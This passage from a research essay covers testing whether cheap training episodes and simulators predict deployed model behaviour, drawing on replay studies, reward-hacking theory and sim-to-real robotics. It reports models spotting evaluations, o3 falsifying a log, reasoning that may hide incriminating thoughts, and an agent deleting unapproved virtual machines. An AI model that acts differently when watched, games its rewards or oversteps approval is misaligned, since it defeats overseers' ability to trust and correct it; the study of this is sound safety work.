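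Some of this closeness is expected, because a replay is a real conversation apart from its last reply, which leaves the detector little evidence. The model was also continuing its own conversations in this comparison. But when GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it stated that it was in an evaluation 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in deployment, so another model's earlier replies do not seem to help it recognise a replay. The staged tests were easy to recognise from features such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. Mathematics competition tests aren't disguised as real use, so the scheming and reward-hacking tests are the fairer comparison.

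Two of the measures depend on what the model writes in its chain of thought. In OpenAI's research on metagaming, one staged test tempted o3 to falsify a log. Between late capability training and release, metagaming on that test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model became better aligned or stopped writing such thoughts down. After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) similarly warned that much better behaviour in future models could mean they have learned to evade detection.

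### When the task gives the test away

Britain's AI Security Institute also reran real programming tasks, with a language model playing the user and the tools, and measured how convincing the reruns were. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, the researchers showed models pairs of records, one real and one rerun, and asked which came from an evaluation. Most models did worse than chance. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

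The models could still pick out the institute's staged scenarios, in which an agent has a chance to sabotage safety research. The scaffold was convincing, at least to models from 2025, but the models often pointed out that the work was more sensitive than anything in the real records. Without reasoning first, the Opus 4.5 preview raised the possibility of a test unprompted in 12.7% of cases in these scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5%.

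The institute argues that suspicion caused by the task matters less if the same tasks occur in deployment, since the model would be just as suspicious there. Replay meets this condition automatically, because its tasks come from users. But it can't include a chance to sabotage safety research until some user has given a model that chance. Before that happens, a developer who wants to know what the model would do has to construct the scenario, and the model may notice that it is artificial.

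### Agents that need tools to answer

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its next step depends on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the tools' outputs, much as Qwen-AgentWorld does for training. They worked with about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's programming agent.

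The simulator, GPT-5.4, had four kinds of help:

- the original record, so that a repeated command could return the original result, including a temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and the replies they received
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 two continuations of the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra help, the judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. In a later test, reported in the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and it picked the simulated version 42% of the time.

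This score measures whether a reply looks real, not whether it is correct. Even a correct reply doesn't show that the simulator is accurate, since *EnvSimBench* found simulators that gave the right reply while getting the underlying state wrong. Comparing misbehaviour rates in replay and in real use is a more useful check. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 in its own Codex sessions, the rates roughly agreed.

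Replay later suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of the model. In one real case, a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The agent could not find machines with those names, so it chose three others and ran a destructive cleanup on them, possibly losing unsaved work. OpenAI published no figures showing how closely the replay results matched real use. Some of the replayed histories also came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result was not purely a forecast. But it compares a stand-in for deployment with real work by agents, which few of the other studies can do.

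OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the monitor relies on that information, some of the fall in flags could be due to less visible evidence rather than less misbehaviour.

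### Replay without private data

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried replay with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had newer models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. WildChat also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though its conversations are more than a year older than the model. But it did far worse on the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work. About two thirds of WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

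Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four developers. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes tests, the two rankings were almost identical. This could mean that a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations predicts its behaviour when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll note that it could equally mean that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as overconfidence. In addition, the judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models.

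### Using the check on training episodes

A developer could reverse the method to measure how closely training episodes resemble deployment. It would run a released model, whose real misbehaviour rates it knows, in the training episodes without updating the model's weights, and apply the same grader. GPT-5.4 lied about tools in about 207 of every 100,000 real replies. If it almost never did so in the training episodes, training on them would have little chance to correct the habit. The developer could also apply the awareness measures to the episodes, because metagaming can increase during training. During o3's reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which it stated that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

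A resemblance would not prove that the training works. To test that, the developer could save a copy of the model before and after a round of cheap training episodes and replay the same real conversations with both. OpenAI already compares successive releases this way, partly because errors in the simulation affect both models and tend to cancel out. The developer would have to keep these conversations out of training, because otherwise the model might improve only on them.

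Replay would still not reveal every misleading reward, because it ends with the new model's reply. If the new model recommends a different television from the old one, the rest of the recorded conversation is still about the old model's choice. To learn what happens after the new reply, the developer would have to simulate it, as Liang and colleagues did for their shoppers, or release the model to a small group of users and wait.

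## How to find the point at which an episode is too cheap

Developers can replay real conversations with a finished model, but by then it is too late to choose which episodes to train it on. To make that choice, they need to know whether more training in a given kind of episode will improve the deployed model or make it worse. They can't work this out from theory for a particular model, but theory helps explain where cheap rewards fail, and researchers have observed the point of failure in a few experiments.

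### A formal definition

Write $J_c(\pi)$ for a policy's average return in cheap episodes and $J_f(\pi)$ for its average return at full fidelity. The cheap reward is misleading if training can reach two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_c(\pi) > J_c(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_f(\pi) < J_f(\pi').$$

This adapts a definition from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022), which calls two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper compares rewards within one environment, but a cheap episode may also differ from deployment in its observations, actions or transitions. Any of these differences can reverse the ranking, for example when the episode ends before a failure shows up.

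In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, all equally valuable to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one, but it can still favor the worse behavior if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning the attic every day earns 1 per day and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the bedroom on nine days out of ten earns an average of only 0.9 per day but is worth 1.9.

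Skalse and colleagues prove that in any finite environment where policies can act at random, two rewards either rank every policy identically or rank some pair in opposite orders, provided neither reward treats all policies as equally good. Language models sample their answers, so they are policies of this kind, and almost any reward used in a cheap episode will rank some pair of them in the wrong order.

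Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A bad pair of policies does no harm if training never moves from the better one to the worse one. They suggest ignoring small differences and weighting each pair by how likely it is to come up in training. That likelihood depends on the model and the length of training as well as the episode, so a fidelity threshold applies only to a particular model and amount of training.

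### Why a high correlation is not enough

Developers usually choose a cheap reward because it tracks what they want in the behaviour they have already seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this by requiring the cheap reward to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking then occurs if optimising the cheap reward leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The correlation can be high before optimisation because the base policy rarely visits the states and actions where the two rewards diverge.

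Suppose a travel assistant can propose 1,000 itineraries. For 999 of them, the judge's score in the cheap episode equals the true value, and these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last itinerary has an impossible connection that the judge overlooks, so it scores 1.1 although its true value is −1. The correlation between score and true value across all 1,000 is about 0.97, but an assistant that picks the itinerary with the highest score will always pick the impossible one.

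Training doesn't go straight to the highest score. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, the best policy for a cheap reward $r_c$ chooses an answer $y$ with probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{r_c(y)/\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If the untrained assistant picks itineraries at random, lowering $\lambda$ has these effects:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Picks the impossible connection | Average cheap score | Average true value |
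|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 13% | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 88% | 1.09 | −0.77 |

Training helps at first because most of the itineraries it favours are better. Then the one favoured itinerary that isn't better quickly comes to dominate. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an exact formula for the loss from a flawed reward, in which the flaw's effect grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

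Errors among the best-scoring answers therefore matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) models a reward that ranks the top tenth of answers correctly but gets most of the rest wrong, and finds that moderate training with it still comes close to the best possible result. Conversely, a judge can agree with experts on nearly every ordinary answer and still be a poor guide for training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested measures of reward models that count only the harmful kinds of error. These predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes only weakly.

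Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty guarantees some improvement over the base policy, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. They recommend penalising changes in the states the agent reaches, because the usual penalty measures only changes in its actions. An agent can act almost exactly like the base policy and still reach a very different state if its one unusual command deletes a database.

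### What the simulation lemma guarantees

If the transitions are cheap, a standard result called the *simulation lemma* limits how far a policy's return in a simulator can be from its return in reality. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, \varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

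$V$ and $\hat{V}$ are the policy's real and simulated returns from the same starting state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in the expected reward in any state. $\varepsilon_T$ is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, summed over all possible next states. Moving 1% of the probability from the right next state to a wrong one makes one probability 0.01 too low and another 0.01 too high, so $\varepsilon_T = 0.02$.

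The squared term reflects how transition errors build up. If a simulator has an independent 1% chance of going wrong at each step, the chance that it goes wrong somewhere in ten steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 10\%.$$

If each of a simulator's replies has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong reply is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. A simulator that works well for short tasks may therefore work poorly for long ones, even though each reply is just as accurate.

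With a perfect reward, a 1% transition error and $\gamma = 0.99$, the lemma allows an error of 99. The largest possible return is 100, so this guarantees almost nothing. Lobel and Parr show that the classic proof counts some of the misplaced probability more than once. Their replacement bound is

$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)},$$

which gives about 50 in the same example. No general bound can be lower, because they construct a case that reaches it. In that case, the real agent earns 1 at every step forever, while the simulated one has a 1% chance per step of falling into a state where it earns nothing and can't leave.

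The bound applies to a single policy run in both the simulator and the real world, but a developer wants to know how much worse a policy trained in the simulator will do in the real world than the best possible policy. Lobel and Parr show that this loss can be twice as large, which brings the guarantee back to about 99.5 out of 100.

Such bounds are too loose to certify most training environments because they assume that every error does as much harm as possible and that the simulator never recovers from it. A simulator that misreports the time in 1% of its replies will probably make a mistake in a 100-step episode, but the mistake may not affect which policy is better. A simulator that is right 99.99% of the time could still reverse the ranking if its only error concerns what happens when an agent deletes a shared folder. The lemma also requires the largest error over all states and actions,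 including those no agent has tried, and nobody can measure that error for real software.

### A turning point that moves with the agent

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt looked for the turning point by experiment. They used a traffic simulator in which the agent drives some of the cars, a simulated epidemic in which it sets social distancing rules, a simulated diabetic patient who needs insulin, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards, which they call proxies, and scored the results with the true reward. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

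| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
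| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Medical risk replaces expected cost | Yes, gradually |

In one traffic task, the agent controls a car joining a highway, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the highway traffic no longer had to make room, but the passengers in the stopped car never got to work. The behavior changed abruptly between one network size and the next, so a developer who extrapolated from the smaller agents would have expected the larger ones to merge too.

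Pan and colleagues also varied three other sources of ability, with one example of each. With more training on a Riverraid proxy, the true reward rose and then fell. This seems to be the proxy with too little weight on smooth movement, and it had looked harmless when only the network's size changed. In traffic, giving the agent finer control of its acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic, testing more of the population gave the agent better information, but the true reward fell slightly.

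Improving one part of an episode can make behaviour worse if another part is still flawed. In the epidemic case, the agent had better information, which would normally make an episode more realistic. But the reward ignored political consequences, so the agent used the information to impose restrictions before the public could see a reason for them.

In all these experiments, the proxy stayed the same while the agent improved. A proxy that worked for a weaker model may fail for a stronger one, so a developer can't assume that a threshold measured on the previous model still holds. Greater ability did not always lower the true reward, though. In Riverraid with the penalty for shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and also earned more of the true reward.

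Pan and colleagues found that proxy and true rewards were positively correlated within most agents' runs, even for agents that had gone wrong, so the proxies were not obviously bad. They also tried to detect bad agents without the true reward, by measuring how far an agent's actions differed from those of a trusted one. Every detector was close to guessing, or worse, on at least one of five tasks. The agents were small networks by today's standards. The true reward came from the same simulators as the proxies, so the study isolates errors in the reward and provides no evidence about simulators with the wrong transitions.

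### Later tests on language models

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, found a similar turning point in language models. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. The cheap judge was a copy of the model being trained, and the expert was a much stronger Claude model. The expert's scores for the model's outputs rose at first, then fell within a few hundred training steps while the cheap judge's scores kept improving.

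They also trained each model directly on the expert's scores to see how much improvement was possible. This raised the expert's score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. Even when stopped at the best point, training with the cheap judge achieved only 8% of that gain for stories and 39% for research plans. The turning point varied widely between runs, so stopping a new run where an earlier one had peaked would be risky.

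When Ye and Benton used written instructions to improve the cheap judge, they trained for 50 steps at a time and then asked the expert to grade about 100 answers. If the score had clearly fallen, they stopped and revised the judge. They checked often because the damage was hard to undo. After 350 steps, even a revised judge generally agreed with the expert less than the original judge had at the start. Fine-tuning the judge on the expert's full explanations worked better and eventually recovered all of the possible gain, with a third as many expert gradings for stories and a tenth as many for research plans.

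The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a likely reason for the delay before the fall. Early in training, the model's answers resemble those the judge was trained on. Stronger training pushes the model towards unusual answers, which the judge scores by superficial signs of quality.

The turning point is sometimes harder to identify. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that used a proxy reward to pick the best of several answers. As the number of answers grew, the true reward sometimes fell from the start, and sometimes fell or stayed flat before recovering. These experiments involved no training, so reinforcement learning may behave differently, but a developer should not assume that the true reward has exactly one peak.

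These experiments vary the judge on tasks with a single answer and no tools. Much less evidence exists for agents. The shopping chatbots trained on immediate feedback served customers worse as training continued. The Qwen team's comparison covers only two simulators and measures skill.

### Simulated and real rankings in robotics

Robotics researchers routinely check whether a simulator ranks policies in the same order as real-world tests do. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) argue that this matters more than whether the simulator looks realistic. They scanned a laboratory, built a virtual copy, and ran nine navigation agents through the same routes in both. The real tests took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

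At first, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their real success rates varied widely. When a simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along it, and some agents had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot stopped on contact. Turning sliding off in the simulated tests raised the correlation to 0.844. On a second measure, which also rewards short routes, the number of pairs of agents ranked in the wrong order fell from nine of 36 to five. Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 simulator settings using the same nine agents, so the correlation would probably be lower for new agents.

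Correlation of scores can miss errors in ranking. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of $n$ policies:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s simulated and real ranks. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. But swapping two policies with real success rates of 80% and 79% counts as much as swapping neighbours with rates of 80% and 40%. *SimFoundry* (2026) therefore also reports the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, this takes the largest real difference between it and any policy that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, then averages over all policies. It is a better guide to how costly a wrong choice could be.

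A simulator can be useful even when its absolute scores are wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below real success, but the simulator preserved the comparison between policies. A simulator can also be reliable for one kind of change and useless for another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with a real robot, using five policies. The table gives the rank correlation when the researchers changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects.

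| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Five policies are too few for precise estimates. If a simulator ordered them at random, $\rho$ would reach 0.7 about 12% of the time. *H2RBench* (2026) pools its results across tasks because rankings of only four methods are unstable. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared eight policies and found a correlation of 0.970 between a learned simulator's ranking and the real-world ranking. More varied trials made the agreement closer.

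Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026), in *YUBI-Real2Sim*, degraded only the robot's camera images. Before any degradation, the policy that did better in the simulator also did better on the real robot in eight of nine comparisons, even though the simulator's success rates were off by 31 points on average. Cutting holes in the simulated background or adding floating blobs reduced the number of matches to seven, and rebuilding the scene with fewer images reduced it to as few as six. One of the comparisons that changed had been nearly tied, at 15 successes against 14 out of 80, so small changes could easily have reversed it. The researchers also tried to predict from image quality which scenes would give the wrong ranking. Their best measure was right in 32 of 45 cases, while assuming that every scene was reliable would have been right in 35.

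A developer could rank copies of a language model by their rate of misconduct in the same way. Some of the copies should have trained heavily on the cheap reward, because a simulator that ranks policies correctly before any of them has had a chance to exploit it may fail once a developer trains against it. Kadian's agents, for example, exploited their simulator.

### A practical procedure

Suppose a developer wants to train a travel assistant to ask before spending money. The developer first decides how to measure success in real use, for example by the share of purchases the traveller had approved. The measure should also count completed bookings, because an assistant that never buys anything would otherwise look perfect.

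The developer then trains five copies of the same starting model, using the same algorithm and number of updates. One copy trains in the cheapest episodes. Each of the other four trains in episodes with one improvement: cluttered messages instead of tidy ones, a working payment tool, realistic failures from the airline's website, or a score given only after the trip. Liu and colleagues suggest similar changes for testing agents, such as decoy tools with the right name but the wrong description, adjustable timeout rates, and hidden fees. The developer then gives all five copies the same full-fidelity test.

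Testing one improvement at a time can give misleading results, as the epidemic experiment showed. The developer should therefore also start from the most realistic episodes it can afford and make one part cheaper at a time. The two series together need ten copies, while testing every combination of four parts would need 16. Repeating at least the most important comparisons would show how much the results vary between training runs.

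The most realistic copy is worth having, even if it is small, because without it a poor result could mean either that the episodes were too cheap or that the model could not learn the task at all. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) had agents play a video game through a camera and a keyboard. An agent trained in simulation failed badly on the physical equipment. Training directly on that equipment reached about 49% of human-level play after ten million steps, which showed that the task was learnable and that the failure came from the simulation.

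During training, the developer saves each copy at regular intervals and measures its cheap and full-fidelity returns. If both rise, the cheap episodes are still helping. If the cheap return rises while the full-fidelity return falls, the developer should go back to an earlier version and repair the episode before continuing. Detecting that fall requires enough test episodes. With 100 episodes and a failure rate of about 20%, the difference in failure rate between two versions has to exceed about 11 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. With 400 episodes, about 6 points is enough.

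Some of the testing should focus on the episodes with the highest cheap scores, where errors do the most damage, but a random sample is still needed to estimate how often failures occur. The developer should also save some full-fidelity tests for the end, because repeatedly using the same test to choose versions and simulator settings makes the final result look better than it is.

### How many clean episodes are enough

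Rare behaviour is much harder to test. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ in each independent episode, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $p$ after a perfect record, the developer needs this chance to be at most 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, evaluators need about 30,000 episodes with no failures, or about 47,000 if there is one failure. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a model given a million tasks a day would misbehave about 100 times a day.

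Comparing two copies takes even more episodes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a copy that misbehaves in 2 of every 10,000 episodes and one that misbehaves in 1, the developer needs about 235,000 episodes from each. About 200 each are enough to tell a rate of 20% from one of 10%. In practice, a developer can locate the threshold only for fairly common behaviour, such as spending without asking, and has to hope that rarer and more serious behaviour follows the same pattern.

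The formula also assumes that the episodes are independent and typical of real use. Thirty thousand variations on 100 tasks provide much less information than 30,000 different tasks, because a model that handles one variation safely will probably handle the others safely too.

### When a realistic test is dangerous or recognisable

The procedure is risky because it gives real tools to copies that the developer expects to behave badly. For some behaviour, the developer can limit the damage and keep the test realistic. The travel assistant could use a card with a low limit and buy refundable tickets for staff who have agreed to take part. Having a person approve each purchase would be safer still, but then the developer could no longer see what the assistant does when its purchases don't need approval.

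A developer cannot acceptably run a fully realistic test of behaviour such as attacking a company's computers, and in 2026 even tests meant to be sealed off reached real companies. The developer can instead test a milder version of the behaviour, or make the tests more realistic in steps and stop before the risk becomes serious. If more cheap training makes the model worse in either of these tests, the developer has good reason to reject the episodes without running a more dangerous test. A good result is less informative because behaviour could still change at the next step, as it did when Pan's agents were made slightly larger and stopped merging into traffic.

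The other objection is that the model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. The measured $J_f$ would then be another cheap return. Work with real users contains nothing simulated for the model to notice, but an unusual selection of tasks or closer monitoring could still reveal the test. To avoid this, the developer can choose tasks at random from ordinary requests and monitor them as it would after release. It can also ask a separate copy of the model to distinguish the test records from ordinary ones, as OpenAI did with its replays.

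Every trained copy needs this check, because training in simulators can change how readily a model suspects a test. One copy might rank first in the full-fidelity comparison only because it is better at spotting tests. If it gives no sign of its suspicion, the developer may discover this only by comparing the test results with ordinary use after a limited release, when some users have already been exposed to the risk.
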